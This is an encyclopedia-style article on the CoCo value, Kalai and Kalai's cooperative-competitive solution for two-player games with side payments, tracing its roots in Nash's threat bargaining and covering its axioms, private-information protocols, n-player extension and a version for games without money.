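# The CoCo value: Kalai and Kalai's cooperative-competitive solution for two-player games

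## Bargaining with threats and side payments before the CoCo value, 1928 to 1963

The CoCo value (short for "cooperative-competitive") is a rule in game theory for deciding what each of two players should receive from a game when they can sign binding agreements and pay each other money. Adam Kalai of Microsoft Research and Ehud Kalai of Northwestern University gave the rule its fullest treatment in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (2013). They compute it by splitting a game into a part where the players' interests coincide and a part where they conflict. For games without private information, this method gives the same payoffs that John Nash, Howard Raiffa and Reinhard Selten had already reached between 1953 and 1960, mostly by asking what the players could threaten to do if talks failed.

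### Payoff tables and the minimax value

Game theorists describe a simple two-player game with a payoff table. Player 1 picks a row, player 2 picks a column without seeing which row, and the cell where the two meet lists player 1's payoff, then player 2's. A strategy is a complete plan for playing the game, so when each player moves only once, at the same time, it is just a row or a column. A player can also use a mixed strategy, which picks the row or column at random with probabilities the player chooses.

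The game theorist Robert Aumann uses the game of matching pennies to show why choosing at random is useful (Aumann, in *Lectures on Game Theory*). Each player shows one side of a coin, and player 1 wins a point from player 2 if the sides match and loses a point if they differ. Any predictable choice loses to an opponent who guesses it. A player who tosses the coin has an expected payoff of zero whatever the opponent does.

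In a zero-sum game such as matching pennies, one player's gain is the other's loss. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies has a minimax value, a number v such that player 1 has a strategy, possibly mixed, that secures at least v on average, and player 2 has one that secures at least −v. Kohlberg and Neyman (2021) explain in *Cooperative strategic games* that player 1's position is therefore worth at least v and player 2's at least −v, and since the two cannot add up to more than zero, they are worth exactly v and −v.

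This argument gives no answer when a game mixes conflict with common interest, as most games do. In *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (2011), Kalai and Kalai use the example of two hot-dog sellers in a beach town. Every day each seller takes a cart either to the airport, which has 80 customers, or to the beach, which has 200. Seller 1 makes $3 per customer and seller 2 makes $1. If both go to the same place, they split its customers equally.

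| | Seller 2 at the airport | Seller 2 at the beach |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller 1 at the airport** | 120, 40 | 240, 200 |
| **Seller 1 at the beach** | 600, 80 | 300, 100 |

Each seller earns more at the beach, whatever the other does. If each cares only about their own earnings, both go there and earn $400 in total. Together they would earn $680 if seller 2 went to the airport instead, but seller 2 would earn $20 less by moving.

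An outcome is Pareto efficient if no change can make one player better off without making the other worse off. Having both carts at the beach is not Pareto efficient. The sellers earn $300 and $100 that way, but they would average $420 and $140 if they tossed a coin each morning to decide who gets the beach alone. To keep to this plan, they need a binding agreement, which is a contract that neither can break after the toss.

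A second assumption, transferable utility, makes the problem much simpler. Under it, both players value money linearly and can pay each other one for one. Kalai and Kalai (2010), in *Engineering Cooperation in Two-Player Strategic Games*, suggest thinking of a player whose utility from x dollars is x. A side payment is money that passes between the players on top of what the game pays. With side payments available, an outcome is efficient exactly when the players' total payoff is as large as possible, so the sellers should collect the $680. They still have to settle how to divide it.

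### Nash's bargaining problem

Nash took up the question of division in general form in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). His model needs only two ingredients. One is the set of payoff pairs that the two people could reach by agreement, including agreements to hold a lottery. The other is the disagreement point, the pair of payoffs they get if they fail to agree. He then laid down conditions that a reasonable answer should meet:

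- The answer is efficient.
- It does not depend on the units in which each person's utility is measured.
- If the situation is symmetrical, both gain equally.
- If some options that the two would not have chosen disappear, the answer stays where it was.

Only one rule meets all of these conditions. If the disagreement point is (d1, d2), the players should choose the available pair (u1, u2) that maximizes the product of their gains, (u1 − d1)(u2 − d2).

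The proof starts by rescaling the two utilities so that the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the point with the largest product is (1, 1). No available point can then have payoffs that add up to more than 2, because lotteries between such a point and (1, 1) would also be available, and some of them would have a product above 1. The set of available points therefore fits inside a symmetrical square with one side along the line u1 + u2 = 2. If every point in that square were available, efficiency and symmetry would make (1, 1) the only possible answer. Shrinking the square back to the original set removes only options that the players had not chosen, so (1, 1) remains the answer.

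Nash's example is a barter between Bill and Jack, who have no money. Under his rule, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife, which leaves Bill 12 units better off and Jack 5. Nash added that when bargainers can use money, and each values it roughly linearly, they end up with equal profits. If the units in the example were dollars, Bill and Jack would gain the most in total by swapping only the book for the pen, toy and knife. Bill would gain $18 and Jack nothing, so Bill would then pay Jack $9. Money lets them choose the trade that creates the most value and decide separately how to divide the gain.

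The hot-dog sellers can also use Nash's rule. Suppose they cannot make side payments and would both go to the beach if talks failed, so the disagreement point is (300, 100). Kalai and Kalai find that the rule then selects the daily coin toss, with average payoffs of (420, 140). The sellers gain $120 and $40, and no other lottery gives a larger product of gains.

### Where the disagreement point comes from

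That calculation took the disagreement point as given, as Nash did in 1950. He considered only cases where neither person can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. Bill can refuse to trade, but he cannot leave Jack worse off than Jack was at the start. Either seller, by contrast, can drive to the beach and take half of the other's customers. Each seller's earnings without a deal depend on what both would do, and a seller might get a better deal by pledging to do something they would not otherwise choose.

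Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his theory to situations of this kind. Kohlberg and Neyman (2015), in *The Cooperative Solution of Stochastic Games*, describe the scheme, "bargaining with variable threats", as having two stages. In the first, each player names a threat, which is the strategy they will use if negotiations break down. The two threats together fix the disagreement point. In the second, the players coordinate on an efficient outcome and share the gains over that point. Because both players anticipate the second stage, they choose their threats only for their effect on the final bargain.

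Kalai and Kalai note that the contest over threats has only one pair of equilibrium payoffs. In the sellers' example, both threaten to go to the beach, which is also where they would go if they expected no agreement, though Kalai and Kalai stress that this match is particular to the example. In an earlier version of the work, published by the RAND Corporation as *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1950), Nash derived the solution in two separate ways, from axioms and from a model of the negotiation itself.

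The scheme assumes that players will carry out their threats, even when doing so hurts them. This is a weakness in a game played only once, because a player gains nothing from a costly punishment after talks have failed. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, later applied similar reasoning to repeated games with contracts, where they find enforcement much less of a problem than in Nash's static setting.

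Raiffa came to the subject from arbitration, independently and at almost the same time. He imagined an arbiter who uses a payoff table to work out a pair of hypothetical strategies for the players, then raises both players' payoffs from the resulting level to an efficient outcome. An arbiter has reason to seek an equitable result, whereas the result of actual haggling may depend on who haggles better. There is more than one way to raise the payoffs, and the economist Trockel counts four different solutions in Raiffa's papers of 1951 and 1953.

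In 1960, Selten took an axiomatic approach to games with transferable utility that are written as trees of successive moves. Osborne and Pitchik report in *Profit-sharing in a collusive industry* that he showed that Nash's threat solution is the only one that satisfies a number of attractive conditions.

### Why the theories agree once money can change hands

Without side payments, the outcome depends on the bargaining rule. The egalitarian rule, which Ehud Kalai studied in 1977, makes the smaller of the two gains as large as possible. From the disagreement point (300, 100), it would give the sellers (360, 160), a gain of $60 each, while Nash's rule gives (420, 140).

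Side payments remove the difference. Write M for the largest total in any cell of the table and (d1, d2) for the payoffs that the threats would produce. An agreement then creates a surplus of M − d1 − d2, and the players can divide it in any proportion at no loss. The egalitarian rule obviously splits it in half. So does Nash's, because two gains with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal. An arbiter who treats the players alike has no ground for any other split. Player 1 therefore receives

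d1 + (M − d1 − d2)/2 = (M + d1 − d2)/2,

and player 2 receives (M − d1 + d2)/2.

These expressions depend on the threats only through the difference d1 − d2, a point that Kohlberg and Neyman credit to Nash. Player 1 wants to maximize this difference and player 2 wants to minimize it. The choice of threats is therefore a zero-sum game whose payoffs are the differences between the two numbers in each cell of the original table. By von Neumann's theorem, this game has a single minimax value, so there is only one final division.

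For the hot-dog sellers, seller 1's lead over seller 2 is $80 or $40 in the airport row and $520 or $200 in the beach row. Seller 1 does better by threatening the beach, whichever location seller 2 threatens. Seller 2 wants a small lead, so it also threatens the beach, where the lead is smaller in both rows. These threats give payoffs of (300, 100), a difference of $200, so the final payoffs are (680 + 200)/2 = 440 for seller 1 and (680 − 200)/2 = 240 for seller 2. To reach them, seller 1 takes the beach and earns $600, seller 2 takes the airport and earns $80, and seller 1 pays seller 2 $160. Both do better than under the coin toss, though seller 2 gains far more.

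Because the sellers' threats happen to be their ordinary best choices, the example hides how much work a threat can do. Kohlberg and Neyman give a table in which it stands out:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 5 | 2, 4 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Up is always better for player 1, and player 2 will answer it with Left, so players who cannot make agreements end at (1, 5). But in the contest over differences, Up leaves player 1 behind by 4 or 2, while Down leaves the players level. Player 1 therefore threatens Down, the difference is zero, and the players share the total of 6 equally. Player 2 is paying player 1 not to play Down, even though Down always gives player 1 less than Up.

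A player's share also depends on how much the threat hurts the player who makes it. If Down and Left gave player 1 a payoff of −1 instead of 0, player 1 could do no better than a difference of −1, and the division would become (2.5, 3.5). In general, a threat improves a player's share when it hurts the other player more than it hurts the one who makes it, and each extra dollar of difference adds fifty cents to that share.

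Another method from the same period does not account for this. Von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern measured each player's strength by the payoff that the player can guarantee alone, against an opponent trying to keep it low. Lloyd Shapley's value, a rule from 1953 for dividing a group's earnings, then gives each of two players that guaranteed amount plus half of whatever is left. In both versions of the table, player 1 can guarantee 1 and player 2 can guarantee 0, so the division stays at (3.5, 2.5), even though player 1 now loses more by carrying out the threat. The method in effect lets player 1 play Up to protect their own payoff and Down to punish player 2 at the same time. Shapley acknowledged in 1953 that it does not separate threats that damage only their target from threats that damage both sides. Nash's differences do separate them, which is a good reason to prefer his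 approach wherever threats also hurt the player making them.

### What was missing in 1963

By the early 1960s, economists had several theories that agreed on two-player games with money, but nobody had combined them. In 1963, John Harsanyi extended Nash's use of threats to games with more than two players, through a rather complex procedure. According to Kohlberg and Neyman, Shapley first defined the solution by the short formula above in 1984, and Adam and Ehud Kalai later found the formula independently.

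Nash's axioms applied to cooperative games in general, and Selten's applied to games described as trees of moves. There was no short list of axioms specifically for games with side payments that a reader could check directly against a payoff table.

The largest gap in these theories was that they all assumed both players know the whole payoff table. Two hot-dog sellers would have had no agreed way to price a weather forecast that only one of them had seen. Selten wrote before game theorists had defined games with private information. In their 2010 draft, Kalai and Kalai point out that the natural extension of Selten's value to such games would not always produce the largest total the players could reach by pooling what they know.

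## Kalai and Kalai's formula, axioms and treatment of private information, 2009 to 2020

Kalai and Kalai (2010), in *Cooperation and Competition in Strategic Games with Private Information*, addressed both the missing axioms and the missing treatment of private information. They had circulated a version of the theory by 2009. They began by deriving the old answer in a new way, splitting the payoff table in two instead of asking what each player could threaten.

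### Splitting a game into two parts

Write player 1's payoffs as a table A and player 2's as a table B. Then

(A, B) = ((A + B)/2, (A + B)/2) + ((A − B)/2, (B − A)/2).

The first pair of tables on the right is the team game, in which both players receive the average of their two payoffs. The second pair is the advantage game, a zero-sum game in which each player receives half the difference between their own payoff and the other's. Solving A = C + D and B = C − D gives C = (A + B)/2 and D = (A − B)/2, so every payoff table has exactly one such split.

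Both parts are easy to solve. In the team game the players want the same thing, so they pick the cell with the largest average. The advantage game has a minimax value, by von Neumann's theorem. The CoCo value adds the two results, so if the largest average is e and the advantage game is worth z to player 1, player 1 receives e + z and player 2 receives e − z. The contest over threats gave the same formula, since e is half the largest total and z is half the difference that the best threats produce.

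For the hot-dog sellers, the best average payoff is $340. The advantage game is worth $100 to seller 1, half of seller 1's $200 lead when both threaten to sell at the beach. The CoCo value is therefore (340 + 100, 340 − 100) = (440, 240), as before.

The sellers place their carts according to the solution of the team game. They use the advantage game only to calculate the payment between them and never actually play it. Seller 1 earns $600 and would owe seller 2 $260 under an equal split, but keeps $100 of that for having the stronger position, and so pays $160. The payment only moves money from one seller to the other, so their combined earnings remain $680.

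A computer can find the CoCo value in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the table's size. It checks each cell once for the team game and solves the advantage game by linear programming, a standard method for optimizing under linear constraints. Kalai and Kalai contrast this with Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone. A game can have many such equilibria, and nobody knows an efficient general way to find one.

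The split also shows that no player receives less than they could guarantee alone. Suppose player 2 uses their minimax strategy from the advantage game. Player 1's payoff is the average of the two payoffs plus half the difference between them. Whatever player 1 does, the average is at most e and half the difference is at most z, so player 1 cannot guarantee more than e + z, their CoCo value.

### The five axioms

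Several rules could pass those tests, so Kalai and Kalai also looked for conditions that only one rule can meet. For games without private information there are five:

- Pareto efficiency: the two values add up to the largest total in any cell.
- Shift invariance: if a player's payoff rises by the same amount in every cell, that player's value rises by that amount and the other's stays put.
- Payoff dominance: if one player's payoff is larger than the other's in every cell, that player's value is at least as large as the other's.
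- Invariance to redundant strategies: adding a row or column that merely reproduces a mixture of existing ones changes nothing.
- Action monotonicity: gaining an extra action never lowers a player's value.

The CoCo value satisfies all five axioms, which is easy to check from basic properties of team games and zero-sum games. For example, an extra row cannot lower the best average in the team game or player 1's minimax value in the advantage game.

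Showing that no other rule satisfies the axioms is harder. Kalai and Kalai take an arbitrary rule that satisfies them and prove that it gives player 1 at least the CoCo value. The hot-dog game can illustrate each step.

We first subtract the CoCo value, (440, 240), from every cell. By shift invariance, the payoffs the rule assigns fall by the same amounts, so we only need to show that seller 1 gets at least zero in the new game. In that game, the largest combined payoff in any cell and the minimax value of the advantage game are both zero.

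Player 1 has a strategy that secures this minimax value. If it is a mixture, we can add it to the table as a new row, which changes nothing because the row is redundant. For seller 1, the strategy is the beach. The payoffs in that row have become (160, −160) and (−140, −140), so seller 1 never gets less than seller 2.

The next step adds an option in the spirit of Raiffa's arbiter. Each player chooses a row or column and also says yes or no to an improvement. If both say yes, both payoffs rise by the same amount until the total is as large as possible. With both carts at the beach, payoffs of (−140, −140) would become (0, 0).

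This option cannot change the values the rule assigns. If player 1 lost the right to say yes, player 2's yes would have no effect. The game would then be the original with every column written twice, so player 1's value would be the same as in the original. Restoring the right gives player 1 more actions, which cannot lower player 1's value. By the same argument, the option cannot lower player 2's value. The largest total payoff is the same with or without the option, and efficiency requires the two values to add up to it, so neither value can rise.

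Finally, we delete all of player 1's actions except the secure row combined with yes. By action monotonicity, this cannot raise player 1's value. In the remaining game, player 1's payoff is still never below player 2's, because the improvements are equal. By payoff dominance, player 1's value is therefore at least player 2's. (The axiom covers only cases where player 1 is strictly ahead, but raising player 1's payoffs by a tiny amount and then applying shift invariance extends the result to ties.) Player 2 can still say yes and bring the total up to zero, so the two values add up to zero, and player 1's must be at least zero. The proof needs the improvement option because, without it, the deletions might have removed the only efficient cell, and the values could have added up to less than zero.

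The same argument applies to player 2, who therefore also gets at least zero. The two amounts add up to zero, so both must be zero, and the rule agrees with the CoCo value.

Without payoff dominance, the other four axioms do not single out the CoCo value. *Cooperative Equilibrium* (2014) analyzes a different rule for games with side payments that satisfies those four. It replaces the advantage game with the amounts that each player can guarantee alone, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's approach did. In one example, the largest total is 5 and the players can guarantee 1 and 2, so the rule gives (2, 3), even though player 1 earns more than player 2 in every cell. The CoCo value is (3, 2). Payoff dominance rules out such reversals by comparing the two players' payoffs directly, which makes sense only because both are sums of money that the players value alike.

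### What the value recommends in small games

Kalai and Kalai begin with an easy case, in which player 1 can spend $1 to give player 2 $101. Player 1 has no reason to do this for nothing. The CoCo value is (50, 50), so player 2 pays player 1 $51, and probably few people would object to this split.

The CoCo value is harder to accept in the up/down game. Player 1 again has the only choice, but acting gives player 1 $1 and player 2 $5, while doing nothing gives both zero. The CoCo value is (3, 3), as in Kohlberg and Neyman's table, even though player 1 would gain from acting without a payment from player 2.

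Kalai and Kalai defend this result with a story about two neighbors who share a lawn. If exactly one of them waters it, that neighbor gains $1 and the other gains $5. If both or neither water it, they gain nothing. The neighbors are in identical positions, so it seems fair that one waters and the other pays $2, leaving each with $3. If neighbor 2's sprinkler is broken, only neighbor 1 can water the lawn, and the situation becomes the up/down game. If the solution to that game were (1, 5), the neighbor who cannot help would do better than the one who can, and each would have a reason to break their own sprinkler before negotiating, an incentive that action monotonicity removes.

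I think the story makes a good case for not punishing people who are able to help.

The axiom also covers actions whose only use is to hurt the other player. The case is weaker for these actions, and later critics focused mainly on them.

Another objection is that player 2 could walk away and become unreachable, leaving player 1 to water the lawn out of self-interest. Kalai and Kalai reply that player 1 could walk away first, after publicly and irrevocably telling a gardener to water only if player 2 pays $2. Player 2 would then pay, since paying leaves $3 and refusing leaves nothing. So (1, 5) is not inevitable once players can commit themselves, but the argument gives little support to (3, 3) in particular, because player 1 could just as well have told the gardener to demand $4. The case for equal division therefore has to rest on the axioms.

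Another pair of games shows how the CoCo value depends on what it would cost a player to carry out a threat. Player 1 can either leave both players with $1 or punish player 2, who then gets nothing. If punishing still leaves player 1 with $1, the CoCo value is (1.5, 0.5). If it costs player 1 $101, leaving a payoff of −$100, the value is (1, 1). Von Neumann and Morgenstern's guarantees are again the same in both games. Kalai and Kalai point out that the folk theorem, which describes the payoffs players can sustain when they repeat a game indefinitely, also fails to distinguish the two games because it depends on the same guarantees.

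### Putting a price on a forecast

In a game with private information, each player sees a signal before choosing, and both know in advance how likely every combination of signals is. The CoCo value still has two parts. In the team game, the players pool their signals and choose the best pair of actions for each combination. In the advantage game, each player keeps their signal secret, and a strategy is a plan for what to do after each possible signal.

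Kalai and Kalai illustrate this with another version of the hot-dog game. The airport always has 80 customers. The beach has 155 on sunny days, which occur one day in ten, and 30 on cloudy days. Seller 1 makes $0.20 per customer and has a perfect forecast, while Seller 2 makes $2 per customer and knows only the odds of sun.

Without an agreement, seller 2 always goes to the airport, and seller 1 goes to the beach on sunny days and the airport on cloudy days. They earn the most together if seller 2 goes to the busier place each day and seller 1 goes to the other. Their average daily earnings are as follows.

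| | Seller 1 | Seller 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | $10.30 | $88 | $98.30 |
| Best joint plan, no payments | $7 | $175 | $182 |
| CoCo value | $55 | $127 | $182 |

The joint plan nearly doubles the total, but without a payment between the sellers, seller 1 would be worse off for sharing the forecast. In the advantage game, both sellers do best to go to the airport whatever the weather, which leaves seller 1 behind by $72. Seller 1 therefore receives $91 minus half of that difference, or $55. To reach this amount, seller 2 pays seller 1 $111 on sunny days and $41 on cloudy ones.

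Less than half of the $55 is payment for the forecast. Without a forecast, the sellers' best plan would be to send seller 1 to the beach and seller 2 to the airport every day, for an average total of $168.50, and the CoCo value would be (48.25, 120.25). The forecast adds $13.50 to the total, which the sellers share equally. Seller 1 gets most of the rest of the $55 for not competing with seller 2.

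Kalai and Kalai need a sixth axiom to single out the CoCo value in games with private information. Under this axiom, monotonicity in information, having less information never raises a player's value. They add a step to their proof in which player 1, after losing all actions but one, also loses all private information. When neither player has private information, the axiom has no effect and, as *Cooperative Equilibrium* notes, the other five are enough.

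Private information also makes computation harder. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with the number of signals, and so does the running time of the method in the 2010 draft. Kalai and Kalai leave open whether a faster method exists.

### Getting players to tell the truth

A contract can easily deliver the CoCo value when both players know the whole payoff table. When players have private information, they also need a reason to report it honestly. Kalai and Kalai model their solution on business partnerships. Partners who split all profits equally both want the total to be as large as possible, so neither gains by misleading the other. If one partner contributes more, the other can compensate them with a separate payment that does not depend on what either reports later.

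Their simpler protocol requires the players to sign up before they see their signals. If either refuses, they play the original game. If both agree, they report their signals, and the contract commits them to the best joint plan for those reports. Each then receives half of the actual total, plus or minus a fixed amount equal to the value of the advantage game.

If it is sunny and seller 1 reports clouds, seller 2 goes to the airport, the total falls from $326 to $191, and seller 1's share falls from $127 to $59.50. The arrangement works only if both sellers can see what each actually earned. They must also agree on the odds in advance, and a seller who already knows something about the weather may prefer not to sign.

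Another protocol works even after the players have seen their signals. Each player says whether they will take part and names a backup action. Those who take part also put a report of their signal in a sealed envelope. If either player declines, both carry out their backup actions. If both accept, they open the reports and choose what to do. Each then receives half of the actual total payoff, plus or minus half the difference between the payoffs that the two backup actions would have produced.

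This protocol requires the players to learn far more afterwards. To calculate the payments, they must know what each would have earned from every pair of actions, including those they did not take. That is plausible for hot-dog sellers, who can reconstruct the whole table once they know the weather and the number of customers at each place.

Taking part honestly is an equilibrium of this protocol, and it gives the players the CoCo value on average. If both always take part, no equilibrium gives either player more than this. But the protocol does not guarantee the CoCo value, because the equilibria of the original game also remain. A player who expects the other to decline loses nothing by declining too.

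The CoCo value can also leave the division unclear once the players know their signals. In one example, player 2 knows which of two equally likely games they are in, and only player 1 can act. Acting earns $2 for player 1 in one game and $2 for player 2 in the other. Before the players know their signals, the CoCo value is (1, 1). But in the game where player 1 earns the money, the players may end up with (1, 1) or (2, 0), depending on which of two equally good backup actions player 1 named.

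Sometimes the players can use a substitute for the missing information. Kalai and Kalai imagine two professional wrestlers competing for $1,000, with a $500 bonus to share if they put on a good show. They earn the bonus only by choreographing the match, but they may disagree about who would win a real fight. They could hold a private practice bout first and agree that its winner will end up with $1,250 and its loser with $250. On average, this gives each wrestler their CoCo value without requiring them to agree on the odds.

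### The limits of observability

These protocols seem to conflict with an earlier result. In 1983, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when a buyer and a seller each privately know what an item is worth to them, in general no voluntary bargaining procedure can ensure that they trade whenever the buyer values the item more, unless an outsider subsidizes it. Each side can get a better price by misstating the item's value, so some worthwhile deals fall through.

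Kalai and Kalai apply the CoCo value to a manufacturer who knows what an item costs to make and a distributor who knows what it will sell for. Either can block the deal by naming an impossible price, so neither has an advantage, and the CoCo value gives each half of the expected gains from trade. Suppose the item costs $40 to make and will sell for $60. Both report honestly, the manufacturer makes the item, and a payment leaves each with $10. If the manufacturer claimed a cost of $55, the payment would be the same, because it depends on the actual cost. If the manufacturer claimed $70, there would be no deal and no profit to share.

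The protocol avoids Myerson and Satterthwaite's impossibility result by dropping their assumption that nobody can check the private values. Both sides eventually see the true cost and revenue. Kalai and Kalai acknowledge that this is not always realistic. Someone selling a work of art may never be able to verify how much the buyer values it.

Salamanca (2018), in *On the Values of Bayesian Cooperative Games with Sidepayments*, argues that this assumption "severely limits its practical applicability" because it excludes auctions and many ordinary sales. He also objects that the CoCo value ignores the players' incentives to lie, and that its definition covers only the stage before anyone has private information.

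His example is a seller who knows whether an item is of high or low quality, with each equally likely. A low-quality item is worth $1 to the seller and $2 to the buyer, and a high-quality one is worth $5 and $6. Trade always creates $1 of value, so the CoCo value gives each side 50 cents by setting the price at $1.50 for low quality and $5.50 for high. If the buyer cannot check the quality, a seller with a low-quality item will claim it is high-quality.

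Salamanca compares this with a solution that Myerson proposed in 1984, which allows only agreements that give everyone a reason to be honest. In Myerson's solution, a low-quality item always sells for $1.50, but a high-quality one sells only one time in ten, for $6. A seller with a low-quality item then gains nothing by lying, since a one-in-ten chance of a $5 profit is worth the same 50 cents as a certain sale. Keeping sellers honest this way means that the two sides trade only 55% of the time and lose 45% of the possible gains.

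Salamanca proves that Myerson's solution gives the same expected payoffs as the CoCo value when the players can verify all private information afterwards. This confirms a connection Kalai and Kalai had conjectured. They had also hoped that a version of the CoCo value for unverifiable information would have its own simple formula. Salamanca regards his result as evidence against this, because Myerson's solution must account for what each player would gain from every possible lie.

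## Extending the value to more players, games without money and learning programs, 2013 to 2025

Kalai and Kalai defined the CoCo value for two players who can pay each other. A game with three players still splits into a common part and a zero-sum part, but, as Kalai and Kalai noted in their 2010 draft, zero-sum games with more than two players have no simple minimax value. Any two of the players may form a coalition against the third, and von Neumann's theorem does not determine which two will.

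### More than two players

One way around this is to treat each possible alliance in turn as a single player facing everybody else. Theorists then combine the results using the Shapley value. If the members of a group arrive one at a time, each arrival raises what those present can earn by some amount. A player's Shapley value is the average of that amount over all possible orders of arrival. If Ann can earn $20 alone, Bob can earn nothing alone, and together they can earn $100, Ann adds $20 when she arrives first and $100 when she arrives second. Her Shapley value is the average of the two, $60, and Bob's is $40.

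Harsanyi's 1963 extension of Nash's theory amounts to taking an average of this kind over a different quantity, which Kohlberg and Neyman call threat power. To find the threat power of a group S, let its members act as one player and everyone else as the opponent, in a zero-sum game whose payoff is the group's total earnings minus the total earnings of the rest. The minimax value of that game is δ(S). For the group of all players there is no opponent, so δ is simply the largest total in the game. The value of player i is then the sum, over every group S that contains i, of

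[(n − s)! (s − 1)! / n!] × δ(S),

where n is the number of players and s is the size of S. The fraction is the share of arrival orders in which the members of S come before everyone else and player i is the last of them to arrive.

With two players, both weights are 1/2. Player 1 receives the CoCo value, which is half the largest total payoff plus half the minimax value of the difference in payoffs. With three players, the weights are 1/3 for the player alone, 1/6 for each of the two pairs that include the player, and 1/3 for all three together.

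Kohlberg and Neyman work through a small example. Players 1 and 2 each choose A or B, while player 3 has no choice to make. If both choose A, all three players receive 2. If both choose B, all three receive 1, and if the choices differ, nobody receives anything. Player 1 alone has a threat power of −2/3, because players 2 and 3 have two payoffs between them to player 1's one. Players 1 and 2 together have a threat power of 2, players 1 and 3 have 2/3, and the largest total is 6. Player 1's value is therefore

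(1/3)(−2/3) + (1/6)(2) + (1/6)(2/3) + (1/3)(6) = 20/9,

or about 2.22. Player 2 gets the same and player 3 gets about 1.56, so player 3 pays each of the others 2/9 for choosing A. Without player 3, the other two would simply receive 2 each.

### Which axioms survive

Kohlberg and Neyman show that this is the only rule that satisfies five axioms. Three are familiar from Shapley's work: the values add up to the largest possible total, interchangeable players receive the same amount, and a null player, who always earns zero and whose actions affect nobody, receives zero. The fourth, additivity, says that when the same people play two unrelated games, each player's value is the sum of their values in each. The fifth, balanced threats, says that if every group has a threat power of zero, every player receives zero.

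The proof first shows that a game's value depends only on its threat powers. For any game G, there is another game U with exactly the opposite threat powers. If the players play both at once, no group has any threat power, so everyone's value is zero. By additivity, the value of G is then the negative of the value of U. Any other game with the same threat powers as G can be paired with the same U, so it has the same value as G. Kohlberg and Neyman then build every possible pattern of threat powers out of two types of simple games. In one type, each member of some group receives a payoff if all of them consent, and otherwise nobody receives anything. The other type has the opposite threat powers. The axioms determine the value of each simple game, and additivity then gives the value of every other game.

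These are not the axioms that Kalai and Kalai used, and the two lists are not equivalent for games with more than two players. Shiran Rachmilevitch proved in *On the difficulty of extending the coco value to games* (2019) that no rule for more than two players can satisfy all five of the Kalais' axioms together with a mild condition on dummy players. The n-player value violates payoff dominance, the axiom that a player who earns more than another in every cell must not end up with less. Kohlberg and Neyman show that it satisfies the other four.

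One of their examples makes the loss easier to accept. Player 1 can either let all four players receive $1 or block the payments, which leaves the others with nothing and player 1 with a loss of $1. Player 1's value is $1.25 and each of the others gets about $0.92. If player 1 is fined ten cents whatever happens, player 1 earns less than every other player under both actions but still has a value of $1.15. With a single opponent, the threat to block would be worthless, because it would leave player 1 $2 worse off and the opponent only $1 worse off. With three opponents, blocking does three times as much damage for the same $2 loss, and player 1 can side with some opponents against the others. Comparing only two players' payoffs misses both advantages.

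The value also fails the seemingly reasonable condition that removing a player who has no choices should not change what the others receive. In the A-or-B game, removing player 3 lowers the others' values from 2.22 to 2. Kohlberg and Neyman argue that the condition is wrong, since a player with no moves can still pay the others to make choices that benefit that player. Removing the player does leave the others' values unchanged if their choices don't affect that player's payoff, because the player then has nothing to pay for.

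### What a position is worth

Kohlberg and Neyman apply the value to bribery in a game where many people each have a project worth $1 and one official can approve all of the projects or none. The official's value is about a quarter of the total output. If the official is allied with a fraction x of the applicants, approving the projects puts the alliance ahead of the rest by 2x − 1 of the output, and blocking them makes the lead zero. The alliance's threat power is therefore the larger of 2x − 1 and zero, which averages one quarter over all values of x from 0 to 1.

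If two officials must both approve, their positions are together worth 5/12 of the output. If either one's approval is enough, they are together worth only 1/12, because each official can undercut the other's threat. An expected penalty for blocking a project without good reason also lowers the official's share. If the penalty equals a fraction c of the lost output, the share falls to (1 − c)²/4, so a penalty of half the loss cuts it from 25% to about 6%. These figures estimate how tempting a bribe would be, not how many officials would take one.

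The scarcity of licenses also affects an official's share. In one example, nine applicants each have a project worth $100. If the official can license all nine, he or she in effect bargains with each applicant separately and gets half the value of each project. If the official can grant only one license, the applicant who gets it will concede $90 of the $100, because any of the other eight could take the license instead.

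The value also applies to games with private information. In one example, firm 1 makes an add-on for firm 2's product and earns 4 if both firms choose the same technology and the market favors it. With two equally likely states of the market and no forecast, firm 1's value is 1.5 and firm 2's is 0.5. If firm 3 knows the state in advance, the total doubles, and the values of firms 1, 2 and 3 become 2, 1 and 1. If a fourth firm also knows the state, competition between the two informed firms reduces their values to 1/3 each and raises firm 2's to 4/3, while firm 1's stays at 2.

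### Games without money

The CoCo value reached new readers in 2014, when people discussed it online as an answer to a puzzle about cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Douglas Hofstadter argued that "superrational" players, who recognize that they reason in the same way, will both cooperate. His argument relies on the symmetry of the game. But suppose mutual cooperation gives Alice 2 and Bob 18, while mutual defection gives each of them 4. Alice then has a good reason to defect, even if she and Bob reason alike. If they cooperate and Bob pays her 8, each ends up with 10, which is also the CoCo value if neither has an advantage in threats.

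The CoCo value requires money, or something else that both players value at a fixed rate. In 2022 Diffractor, a pseudonymous writer on decision theory, proposed the CoCo equilibrium, which works without either. The efficient outcomes form a curve when plotted with player 1's utility on one axis and player 2's on the other. The slope at any point on the curve gives the rate at which the players can trade a little of one's utility for a little of the other's. The method uses that rate to convert both players' payoffs into an imaginary currency, calculates the CoCo value in that currency, and converts the result back into utilities. If the result is the point where the calculation began, that point is a CoCo equilibrium, and neither player would owe the other a payment there.

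Suppose two players can reach any point on a straight line from (3, 0) to (0, 1), and both get zero if either refuses to agree. Along this line, one unit of player 2's utility always trades for three of player 1's, so each unit of player 1's utility can count as one credit and each of player 2's as three. Every efficient point is then worth 3 credits in total. Either player can force a tie by refusing, so neither has an advantage, and each should get 1.5 credits. Converting back to utilities gives (1.5, 0.5). Nash's rule selects the same point because it is the point on the line with the largest product of gains.

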